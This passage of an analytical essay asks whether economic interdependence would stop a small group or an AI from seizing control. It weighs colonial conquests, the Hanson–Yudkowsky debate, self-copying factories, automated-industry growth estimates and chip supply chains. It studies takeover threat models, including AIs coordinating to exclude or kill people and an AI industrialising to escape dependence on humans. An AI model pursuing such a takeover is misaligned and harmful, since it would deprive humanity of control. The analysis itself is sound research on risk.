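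The conquerors were therefore small in number but far from self-sufficient. Their success is evidence that a small group can gain political control of a much larger society, and it fits with Hanson's view that such a group needs partners. It also shows that the need for partners may give little protection. The allies had their own good reasons for joining, and most couldn't have known how many more Spaniards would follow. After Tenochtitlan fell, Cortés "asserted Spanish authority over the native groups that had allied with him", according to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*. Tlaxcala was rid of a hostile neighbour and kept some privileges, but it was now under Spanish rule.

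Cortés didn't keep control for long either. According to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*, he became perhaps the wealthiest man in the Americas, and the Spanish Crown then curtailed his power. He had relied on Spain for ships, weapons, reinforcements and legal authority, so lasting political control went to a large incumbent state in Europe.

Disease complicates the American cases, since epidemics killed enemies and rulers before and during the fighting, but it is much less of a problem for Kokotajlo's remaining example. Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed Portugal's possessions in Asia from 1509, set out to control the Indian Ocean's trade by seizing its main ports. According to Kokotajlo's post, he usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but failed to capture Aden in 1513, and merchants continued to send spices through the Red Sea.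 Kokotajlo therefore overstates Albuquerque's success in saying that he had completed the plan by 1513.

Portugal relied on others in Asia too. A local commander named Timoji urged Albuquerque to attack Goa and helped him do it, and the ruler of Cochin welcomed the Portuguese as allies against a rival port. The Portuguese made much of their money by taxing Asian merchants, so they needed those merchants to stay in business. They controlled harbours and sea routes, but not most of the land, people or output.

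Societies without a central government often resisted Spain far longer than the two empires did. The last independent Maya kingdom, at Lake Petén Itzá in present-day Guatemala, held out until 1697, and the Mapuche of southern Chile kept most of their territory until the 1880s. They had no emperor to capture and no empire-wide tribute to take over. Distance, forests and a lack of gold also discouraged the Spaniards, but the contrast suggests that a centralised system can help whoever seizes its centre.

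### When connections protect and when they expose

How much a connection exposes an incumbent depends first on how easily the incumbent can replace its partner. Suppose a manufacturer needs ten inputs and each supplier has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. With one supplier for each input, the manufacturer has about a 10 percent chance of having to stop production. With two suppliers for each input, and failures that are independent, the chance falls to 0.1 percent, even though the manufacturer has twice as many connections. Most of that added safety disappears if both suppliers buy the same part from the same factory.

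For interdependence to protect an incumbent, its partners must also prefer it to the newcomer. Toyota's suppliers rushed to help after the 1997 fire because they expected to keep doing business with the company, whereas Tlaxcala had strong reasons to help the Aztecs' enemies. An empire that lives on tribute depends on its subjects as much as a carmaker depends on its suppliers, but the subjects may gain from the empire's defeat.

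When the threat is a better method, the incumbent's partners have to change too. The coal wagons were an obstacle because their owners could refuse to change, and British firms in the overtaking model stay with the old method because none gains by moving first. Connections protect an incumbent best when it can replace its suppliers, offer its partners more than a rival would, and get them to change together. A newcomer is safe from a failure that spreads through the incumbent's suppliers only if it doesn't use the same ones, and a small newcomer that has avoided them has usually given up much of its income by doing so.

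## Whether a technological jump removes the need for partners

A technological jump is a large gain in capability that one group makes much faster than others can copy it. If the new capability let the group make everything it used to buy, its need for suppliers would no longer hold it back. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely this was when they debated the future of AI on Overcoming Bias in late 2008.

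Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that long-term historical trends were suggestive but weak evidence. In *Friendliness Factors*, they also discussed what would make one competitor's lead larger or smaller. Yudkowsky wanted these factors to include how differently the competitors were designed and how quickly a competitor's output became an input to its own further work.

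Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that a single AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it at less than 1 percent and understood Yudkowsky to put it at more than 10 percent. Both estimates were for an AI that programmers write directly. Hanson expected emulations, or "ems", to come first. An em is a working copy of a particular human brain, run on a computer.

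### A factory that makes its own inputs

Yudkowsky gave his fullest reply on trade in an essay about nanotechnology that November. He conceded that nobody had turned an early lead in computing into control of the world, and he thought this was partly because computer companies depend on so many others. His example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who hoped to use computers to make people better at improving computers. However good Engelbart's software became, he would still have had to buy chips from Intel and power from the electric company.

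A software firm that keeps its methods secret can't improve the chips it buys or make its electricity cheaper. Its improvements lead to further ones only in the work it does itself. Suppose each improvement leads, on average, to *k* more of the same size. The total is then

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

as long as *k* is below 1. If *k* is 0.5, one improvement eventually becomes two, and if *k* is 0.9, it becomes ten. If *k* is 1 or more, the improvements continue until something else stops them, as in a nuclear chain reaction. A firm that makes its own chips has a higher *k*, because better chips help it design still better ones. Yudkowsky doubted that Engelbart could have reached 1 even with his own chip factory and power station.

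Yudkowsky guessed that someone in 1950 who was sent a modern computer couldn't use it to take over the world, since nobody there could make the chips. He thought Drexler's molecular factories, which would build things atom by atom, might be different. Atoms of the same kind are identical, so the surroundings would offer an unlimited supply of perfect spare parts. A factory that could build solar cells and copies of itself might need very little from anyone else. With a library of designs, it might be enough to take over the world.

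Hanson found this kind of growth mathematics unpersuasive because dozens of things speed one another up in a real economy, and the usual result is still ordinary exponential growth. A model that includes only two of them and leaves out diminishing returns can easily predict explosive growth.

The nanotechnology essay also gives several reasons to expect a gradual change. A machine might make 25, 50, 90 or 99 percent of itself and still need "one last expensive computer chip". If 25 countries were racing, then by the time one reached 100 percent, the others would have machines nearly as good. Self-copying machines also aren't weapons, and somebody would still have to design and debug the weapons. Yudkowsky noted that debugging software already took an international supply chain of millions of programmers. He was willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive without giving any country,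 company or small group a sudden advantage.

Yudkowsky was more worried about a group that could do its own research as well as its own manufacturing. He imagined one country developing working brain emulations a day before anyone else, in a world that already had molecular factories. If the emulations ran 10,000 times as fast as people, they could do more than a year's research in an hour. If they used that research to make themselves ten times faster, they could do another eleven years' research in the next hour. Yudkowsky didn't expect events to happen this way, but he argued that races become less stable as competitors bring more of their supply chain and research in-house.

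His argument depends more on the research than on the factories. In 1999, replying to Hanson, he expected that only a country or a very large laboratory could use nanotechnology to take over suddenly. He made an exception for a small laboratory if AI could already do part of the design work. In his account, then, a small group is dangerous mainly because AI replaces the thousands of engineers the group would otherwise need.

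### Trade among AIs

In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky added that AI projects would find it harder than nanotechnology projects to trade improvements, because their AIs would think so differently. In a live debate in 2011, he compared AI projects to species, which exchange genes only among their own members.

Hanson thought that whether a technological jump removes the need for partners depends on where an AI's ability comes from. He distinguished an AI's architecture, or basic design, from its content, the many smaller pieces of knowledge it accumulates. If content matters most and developers follow common standards, they can sell content to one another, and none will get far ahead. To get far ahead through architecture, a project would need a long series of powerful insights that others lacked. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million,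 which Hanson considered nowhere near enough.

The later history of AI partly supports both of them. Most leading language models use versions of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, so the architecture spread widely. But developers can't simply cut a skill out of one model and insert it into another with a different structure. They can train a model on another model's answers, which is closer to imitation than to trade in parts.

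Even if AIs traded freely, people might get nothing from it, because an improvement to an AI's code can't easily be applied to a human brain. Yudkowsky thought that many AIs could develop at the same pace, trade with one another and agree to exclude people. He told Hanson that it was much easier to argue that no AI would develop faster than the others than to argue that AIs as a group would not develop faster than humanity.

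Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that excluding or killing people would put those institutions at risk. Yudkowsky thought AIs could easily coordinate against slow, defenceless people who contributed nothing.

Hanson was relying here on law rather than economic interdependence. Trade with Britain did little for Indian weavers once British factories could replace their cloth, and people who had nothing to sell to AIs would be in a similar position. They could still own land or shares, but they would benefit from them only while AIs respected their ownership.

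### Hanson's objections

During the debate, Hanson posted *Selections from my 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky"*, arguing that a local takeover requires a very powerful area of technology whose progress depends only on advances made within it. A small group must be able to keep producing those advances, and they must be enough to take over the world without matching advances in other areas.

Hanson complained that people who feared a takeover assumed all this without showing it. The criticism is fair for the molecular factory, because Yudkowsky described a machine that needs no suppliers and then concluded that its owner would need none. But Hanson's evidence was that earlier technologies had not worked that way, which does not show that such a machine is impossible.

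A few days later, Hanson argued in *Total Tech Wars* that interdependence is partly a choice. Carl Shulman, another participant in the debate, had suggested that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would nationalise a company close to developing ems. Hanson answered that people can see any new technology as a weapon in a total war, and that if enough of them do, they stop trading and sharing and bring the war about. He thought it far better for firms developing ems to seek profits and accept interdependence, expecting others to do the same.

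He conceded that one group might make the final breakthrough in emulation when computers were already very cheap. That group could then become enormously wealthy and, if it believed it was at war, might convert its wealth into overwhelming military power. But he argued that every major technology brings someone large gains, and asked why this one should lead to total war when others hadn't.

One reader answered that a group with a brief but crushing advantage might sensibly use it whatever anyone else believed. This objection is a serious problem for the idea of chosen interdependence. A firm that can't manage without its suppliers has to keep dealing with them, but one that merely prefers to trade can stop, and a new director or government could make it stop.

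### Whether past patterns still apply

Hanson's remaining argument was that history deserves weight. In *Parsing The Parable*, he wrote that comparing a future event with similar past ones is usually about as valuable as working out its causes. When a subject is very uncertain, people disagree more about which past cases are similar, but also about which causes matter.

Yudkowsky agreed that comparison works well for familiar problems. People usually estimate how long a project will take more accurately by asking how long similar projects took than by imagining each step. For a moon rocket, engineers can calculate the result because they understand every part. Yudkowsky thought neither method would work for advanced AI, because the causes themselves would change. He thought one could only reason about those causes and draw rough conclusions where the arguments strongly favored one answer.

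Yudkowsky illustrated this with Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers thinking at human speed produced that trend. However long it had lasted, he expected progress to speed up if minds a million times faster took over the work, though he wouldn't say by how much.

Hanson gave a probability of between one-quarter and one-half that the series of growth modes would not continue. His estimate of less than 1 percent for a sudden takeover therefore can't rest on the trend alone. He must also have thought that most of the ways the trend could break would not end with one AI in control.

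A later critique, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, asks what rule of inference justifies continuing Hanson's series. It compares this to predicting the effects of a 100-megaton bomb on New York, where one would start with the energy of the explosion and the economic damage.

Applying the same test to interdependence means asking what causes it. One cause is that nobody can learn every trade, and a small group has too few people to cover them all. An AI that could learn any trade and run as many copies would remove that cause. Another is that production requires mines, machine tools and power stations, which take time to build and need physical sites. Copying software wouldn't remove that cause. History is therefore a better guide to how long a group will need other people's materials and machines than to how long it will need their expertise.

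Yudkowsky later asked, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), why the leading country doesn't keep pulling further ahead, since the more a country knows, the faster it should learn. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. One reader added that civilisations with little contact, such as those of Europe and the Americas before Columbus, developed very unequally.

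If this is right, a group whose knowledge didn't spread would not face the main constraint that has kept leaders from pulling far ahead, even if it traded goods every day. The argument concerns copying, and China could have learned much of what it did without trade, from books, visitors and students abroad.

### A firm that buys widely and shares little

Some firms fall between a self-sufficient group and an ordinary company because they buy what they need but keep some of their tools private. The commenter who raised this case in 2008, using Google as the example, thought such a firm could absorb the lost sales of those tools a little at a time. The commenter argued that if the firm did this in enough fields, it would keep getting further ahead, at least until competition regulators noticed.

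AI makes it easier to keep a technology secret. A reader of *Total Tech Wars* pointed out that machine intelligence would probably run on its owner's servers. The owner could then sell its work without giving customers a copy to take apart, whereas nineteenth-century machine-makers had to hand over the machine.

The firm still has to find enough suppliers as it grows. Suppose it begins with 0.1 percent of world output, doubles its output every year and spends half its revenue on things it can't make. After five years, it produces the equivalent of 3 percent of the original world economy and buys less than 2 percent. Its suppliers could probably keep up. After nine years, it produces 51 percent and has to buy 26 percent. Suppliers still using their old methods can't double their deliveries every year, so the firm's growth slows to the rate of theirs.

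The firm can avoid this by giving its suppliers better methods, but its rivals are then more likely to get them. It can also make the inputs itself, but that requires something like Yudkowsky's factory. Dependence on suppliers therefore does more to stop a firm from becoming dominant while keeping its methods secret than to stop it from becoming large. Once it is large, it may have enough money and political influence to dictate terms.

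Whether a smaller rival still needs partners depends largely on how widely useful its private tools are. Tools for a single industry would help it little outside that industry. An AI that could do most office work would help it in nearly every industry, including the ones that supply it.

### Closure

Engineers have studied what a factory would need to make another like itself. The mathematician John von Neumann began the theory of self-reproducing machines in the 1940s. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he imagined an automaton floating in a large container with a practically unlimited supply of ready-made parts, which it picked up and joined by following a stored description of itself. Assuming ready-made parts let him solve the logical problem of how a machine can copy itself without addressing how the parts would be made.

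Closure is the share of its own parts that a system can make. RepRap, an open-source 3D printer from the 2000s, could print about half its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. People had to supply the motors and electronics and assemble the new machine. A factory with high closure can still depend on others for raw materials, energy, labour or designs.

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a self-copying factory for the Moon. It would start as a seed of about 100 tons and build another factory of the same size in about a year, using lunar soil and solar power. The group thought the factory could make 90 to 96 percent of what it needed. The rest would come from Earth, including what engineers call "vitamins", items that weigh little but are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

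Factories that make all but the last few percent of their inputs, measured by mass, still depend on imports more than that figure suggests. If the factories double every year, their imports have to double too.

| Closure | Imports for each 100-ton copy | Imports in the tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tons | 5,120 tons |
| 96% | 4 tons | 2,048 tons |
| 99% | 1 ton | 512 tons |
| 100% | none | none |

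At 96 percent closure, if suppliers never sent more than 4 tons a year, the factories could add only one copy a year, so there would be 11 after ten years rather than 1,024. A system that makes nearly all of itself can therefore still depend completely on whoever makes the rest. Weight is also a poor measure of how hard something is to make, since a few kilograms of chips may require a larger industry than thousands of tons of steel.

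Philip Metzger and colleagues proposed a more gradual approach in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2013). Their lunar industry would begin with simple equipment that could not fully copy itself, operated remotely from Earth. Each generation of machines would make more of the next, with electronics and other difficult parts coming from Earth at first. In their model, about 12 tons of equipment sent over some 20 years could grow into 156 tons with 60 humanoid robots. With 41 tons sent and faster manufacturing, the industry could reach 40,000 tons and 100,000 robots.

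Over 20 years, these figures work out to average doubling times of about five years in the smaller case and two in the larger. The true times would be shorter, because much of the equipment arrives after the first landing. Nobody has built either this system or NASA's, and both would start with machines that an advanced economy on Earth has designed and made.

### How fast automated industry could double

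More recent studies cover industry on Earth, where closure is easier because other factories already exist. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Better-trained workers might double physical output, better management might triple it, and moving people into manual jobs might double it again, for a total of about tenfold. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories that use existing physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. The third stage is nanotechnology.

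The first stage depends on very large numbers of human workers, so an AI company would need their cooperation just when its output began to rise. Yearly doubling would also be much faster than recent growth. *The Industrial Explosion* reports that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Past growth in the number of robots may be a poor guide to future growth, since people ran the factories that made them. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) treats robots building robots as a separate process and notes that nobody has yet measured how the output of that process depends on the number of robots.

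In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving, the successor to Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate the rate from records of what American industries buy. He assumed that AI could do all human work and that nothing else about production improved. Growth is then limited by how quickly machines and factories can make more machines and factories.

In a simple economy with one product, that rate is

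*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*)/*b*

Here *a* is the share of output that production uses up, *d* is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and *b* is the value of equipment needed to produce one unit a year. If *a* is 0.5, *d* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.8, the economy can grow at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year and double in 1.4 years. Binder applied the same reasoning to 398 American industries and found the mix that grows fastest, using a method von Neumann worked out in the 1930s.

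Today's economy grows much more slowly than one with robot workers could, because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and most investment replaces old equipment. More factories would also add little without more workers to run them. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, so labour would no longer limit growth.

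The longer version of the study, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, allows for construction delays and doubles the cost of mining equipment to account for poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels. With all output reinvested, the economy doubles in 9 to 14 months, depending on how many hours a week the factories run. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive raises the doubling time at today's working hours to just over two years, not counting construction delays. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months with faster production methods.

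| Estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| World's robots, most recent doubling | 6 years |
| NASA's lunar factory | about 1 year |
| *The Industrial Explosion*, robot factories with existing technology | about 1 year |
| Binder, existing methods, everything reinvested | 9–14 months |
| Binder, existing methods, people consume part of the output | 1.2–2.2 years |
| Binder, faster methods | 4–8 months |

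These figures describe an economy that has already shifted towards machinery, metals and construction. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, the American economy needs roughly four years after full automation to double its energy production, and about half as long to double it again. Machinery output can double within months because the country starts with so little of it, while power stations take much longer to build.

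Automating production matters more here than automating research. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economic models and finds that automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it without automated production. An AI company that had replaced its own researchers but still relied on other people's factories would therefore lack the more important kind of automation.

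### The inputs that remain hardest to replace

Advanced chips are the most disputed input. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* expected them to limit growth because chip-making is extremely complex and new capacity takes a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment the economy needs, so it could afford to spend far more on them. He acknowledged that he hadn't studied the problem in detail and that his broad industry categories might hide it.

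His method is poorly suited to finding such a bottleneck because it leaves out foreign trade and treats everything within an industry as one product. In effect, it assumes that the United States could make the chips and machines it now imports as readily as it makes similar goods. That may become true, but it is close to assuming full closure for the parts that both the NASA group and Yudkowsky expected to come last.

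Raw materials look like a smaller obstacle for the world as a whole. Mining is only about 1 percent of output in Binder's automated economy, so even much more expensive ore would hardly slow it. Copper ore mined today contains about a quarter as much metal as ore mined in 1900, but aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. Oil is the exception, because building four times today's stock of factories and equipment with present methods would use up most of the remaining oil. An economy that ran on solar or nuclear power instead would take closer to two years to double.

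Binder asks whether there are enough minerals for an automated economy. Even if the world has plenty of copper, a particular AI company may own none of it. A small group would need permission to mine the minerals or the power to take them.

The same difference affects his answer to the objection that AI might fail to automate some tasks. He calculates that if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers, because those who did the other 19 can switch to the remaining one. This works for a country that can draw on its whole workforce, but a company with a thousand employees would have to hire almost everyone from outside as it grew.

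The need for finance could also tie an economy to its partners. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines when automation can pay for its own expansion without wage earners' savings. A heavily automated economy may still depend on those savings to fund further investment.

A small group's biggest problem is its size, because real factories have a minimum size. In Binder's equations, one-millionth of a steel mill produces one-millionth as much steel, so an economy grows at the same rate whether it is large or tiny. His model of the United States contains about $34 trillion of equipment and buildings. A copy at one hundred-thousandth the scale would have $340 million in total, while a single leading-edge chip factory costs more than $10 billion.

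If a group could overcome this, it might not need partners for long. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* includes a simple model in which investors divert a fraction *s* of national output, *Y*, into a fully automated sector that also reinvests everything it makes. Its capital, *K*, grows according to

d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*

so after *t* years

*K* = (*sY*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)

Assume that *g* is 0.6 and that the new sector needs capital worth three years of national output. If 13 percent of output is invested in the sector each year, it matches the old economy in about five years. At 0.1 percent, it takes about 12 years, and at 0.001 percent, or roughly $300 million a year in the United States, it takes about 20. Each tenfold cut in investment adds only about four years.

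The sector's dependence on others falls even faster. The ratio of what it reinvests to what it receives from outside is e^(*gt*) − 1, whatever the size of *s*. At the same growth rate, the ratio reaches ten after four years. If outsiders then stopped investing, the sector would hardly slow down. This result is the strongest support in these studies for Yudkowsky's view, but it holds only if the sector makes all its own inputs from the start. If it still needed 1 percent of its inputs from an outside supplier, that supplier could stop its growth at any time.

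Self-sufficiency would probably come gradually, and estimates of the time needed vary widely. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) puts the time at several decades to a century for an AI that builds its own industry in space. For most of that time, the AI would still benefit from complex equipment, energy and capital from Earth, and might depend on them heavily.

Yudkowsky's timetable was much shorter, though he did not insist on a week. He told Hanson that an AI might need some years to reach the critical point, and that his argument would still hold if the rapid growth that followed took two years. Existing factories and methods allow only one or two doublings in two years, so an AI that wanted to become independent that quickly would need much better manufacturing technology than anyone has now. Until it had that technology, it would have to buy equipment from people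 who could raise their prices, study what it was building or refuse to sell.

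## How dependent the leading AI developers are on others

The leading AI companies in late 2026 could not operate without suppliers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train their own models, but none of them can manufacture advanced chips. Google designs some of its own chips and pays other companies to make them.

### From a design to a data centre

Nvidia's B300 is typical of the chips that AI developers buy or rent. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chip with software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Nvidia doesn't own a chip factory, so TSMC, in Taiwan, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers.

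TSMC prints the finest layers of its chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the previous generation of machines. EUV machines produce this light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, and it has irreplaceable suppliers of its own, such as the German firm Zeiss, which makes the mirrors.

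Each B300 combines two large processors with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to avoid delaying them. Three companies make most HBM, and SK Hynix, in South Korea, is the largest. TSMC mounts the processors and memory on a thin layer that carries signals between them. When TSMC began making this generation of processors in Arizona in 2025, it still had to send them to Taiwan for mounting.

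The table's shares for design software, fabrication and memory are from 2024 or 2025. The memory figure comes from the research firm Counterpoint.

| Step | Main supplier | Share | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany) | about 75% together | smaller firms, some of them Chinese |
| Chip design | Nvidia (US) | about 6 million AI chips in 2026 | Google with Broadcom, AMD, Huawei |
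| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | none |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | about 70% of contract chipmaking, and more of the most advanced | Samsung, Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | 62% | Micron, Samsung |
| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | most AI chips | Amkor, ASE, Intel |

Most of the finished chips go to American data centres. The United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter. Data centres also need electricity, and China generates twice as much as the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's continuing expansion of its power supply could help it narrow the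 gap in AI.

Hanson's claim also requires the partners to share in the gains. They do, but a supplier's share depends on more than how hard it is to replace. In 2024, ASML kept about 51 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, and TSMC kept about 56. Nvidia, which has several competitors, kept about 75.

Shortages can raise a supplier's share quickly. Memory has been scarce since 2025, which has benefited CXMT, China's leading memory maker, among others. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was seven times that of a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. CXMT's chief executive credited higher prices as well as more production. An AI boom led by American companies thus enriched a Chinese firm that did not have to copy their models, which is the mechanism Hanson described.

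### China's attempt to do without foreign suppliers

China is trying to build the whole chip supply chain at home, which makes it a large test of self-sufficiency. It began supporting its chip industry heavily in 2014 and gained another reason to do so in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Dutch government had already stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to China.

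By volume the programme looks very successful. Wang (2026), in *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*, reports that China produced 484 billion chips in 2025, up from 109 billion in 2015. But this total counts a washing machine's controller the same as an AI processor. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, explains that Chinese factories now run at full capacity and make money on older kinds of chip, but large gaps remain in lithography, precision measurement and the most advanced chips.

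SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, can make chips of the "7-nanometre" class, which TSMC first sold in 2018. It exposes the same layer several times with 193-nanometre light instead of using EUV. Every extra pass costs money and can spoil some of the chips. If a chip needs 30 extra passes and each ruins 1 percent of the chips, only about 74 percent survive.

Reports of SMIC's actual costs and yields are old and come from unnamed insiders. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for comparable chips. A year later it reported that about 40 percent of Huawei's latest AI processors worked, double the earlier share. SMIC's capacity is also small. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this as a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than any shortage of good designs.

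The result is a large gap in computing power. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's total. Huawei's flagship chip has about one-seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Multiplying the ratios for chip output and B300 performance gives Huawei roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until at least 2030.

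Huawei plans to compensate by connecting more chips. Nvidia links 72 at full speed in one rack, while Huawei plans systems of 8,192, in which distant chips communicate more slowly. Huawei also plans to start stacking processors on top of one another in 2030, but Nvidia may do so in 2028 with better processors.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, counted cooling units in satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. From these they estimated how much power the buildings could use, and then how many chips they held. Their estimate was the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. The largest in the world, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

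China has made some progress on lithography. In July 2026 it began producing its own 193-nanometre machines that print through water, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it produces 15 watts, whereas ASML's commercial machines use several hundred. The company claims that 90 percent of the components are Chinese and expects to sell the source within three to five years.

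A light source is only one part of an EUV machine. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a commercially useful machine within a decade. One, the materials scientist Ahn Jin-ho, suspected that China publicised the prototype partly to persuade other governments that their restrictions were pointless. Even if the claim of 90 percent is right, the remaining 10 percent could still stop production, as it could in NASA's lunar factory.

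Even China's domestic AI chips have depended in part on foreign suppliers. In 2025, the analysis firm TechInsights took apart samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C and found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled such parts before tighter controls cut it off. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC also relies on foreign machines it bought earlier, just as French spinners during Napoleon's blockade relied on what they had already learned from Britain.

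### Whether export controls slowed China or spurred it on

The case that export controls slowed China is strongest where China has no substitute for a foreign machine. Without EUV lithography machines, SMIC can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC, and Somala and Bye attribute much of Huawei's disadvantage to this. Some of the gap would exist even without the controls, because TSMC was already well ahead in 2019.

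The main argument that the controls spurred China on is that they gave Chinese chipmakers more customers at home. Few Chinese companies wanted Huawei's chips while they could buy Nvidia's best. SMIC earned about two-thirds of its revenue in China in 2021, and by the third quarter of 2026 the share had reached 90.8 percent, according to Ma (2026) in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*, another Global Times report. Huawei has also brought its next AI chip forward by nine months to early 2027, according to Ma (2026) in *China's chip push gains momentum*.

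Industry observers in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper with an interest in presenting the controls as futile, called the move to Chinese chips irreversible whatever Washington does. Chinese chipmakers' financial results are also poor evidence about the controls, because the AI boom has raised demand everywhere. *Profits in China's chipmaking sector soar 2,500% in first half* (Cao, 2026) links the jump in profits to the global construction of data centres. SMIC's record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion was still less than a tenth of TSMC's quarterly revenue a year earlier.

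Both effects are probably real, but they work at different speeds. Within months, the controls reduced the computing power China could obtain, while the industry they encouraged needs many years to replace what was lost. A rival that wants to catch up soon is therefore worse off for being cut off, even if its successors in the 2030s have a stronger industry as a result.

China has 1.4 billion people, a vast manufacturing sector and a government willing to pay for years of losses, but after more than a decade of effort it still can't make the most advanced chips. A company or laboratory that tried to do the same with present methods would lack those advantages and do much worse.

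### Rare earths and retaliation

The United States also depends on China. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for motors, disk drives and precision machinery. CFR notes that Nvidia, whose chips China wants, relies heavily on Chinese critical minerals.

Both governments used these dependencies in 2025. In April, after President Trump raised tariffs sharply, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and magnets containing them. The United States blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. Ford had to stop making one of its cars in Chicago for a week in May because it ran out of magnets. Washington then also restricted sales of chip-design software to China, but lifted that restriction in July after China agreed to speed up its licences. Washington also agreed to let Nvidia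 sell the H20 there again.

Chinese officials responded by discouraging companies from buying the H20. The government evidently cared more about protecting the market for domestic chips than about getting immediate access to a mediocre foreign chip. Britain's ban on machine exports had caused a similar problem by giving Belgian and Swiss machine-makers more customers.

The dispute worsened in the autumn. In late September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by companies already on its lists. On 9 October China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the value. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. Three weeks later he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, and each side suspended its newest restrictions for a year. In December Trump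 agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip than the H20.

The threat of being cut off won concessions before either country could develop substitutes. China could retaliate only because others needed its rare earths, so trade gave it a defence that a self-sufficient rival would not have. But using the threat encouraged the other side to become less dependent. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

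An incumbent that tries to cut off a rival needs its partners to cooperate. American restrictions on chipmaking equipment would have achieved much less if the Netherlands and Japan had kept selling it. Washington could pressure ASML because its machines contain American parts, but no one has comparable influence over every company that rents out computers.

### How far behind the followers are

A good way to measure how quickly AI capabilities spread is to compare the best closed models, which companies run on their own computers, with the best open-weight models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can run and modify the model. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

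*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on an index of many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights in November 2026. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

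Other tests give longer lags.

| Test | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, broad index | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, broad index | May 2026 | 4 months |
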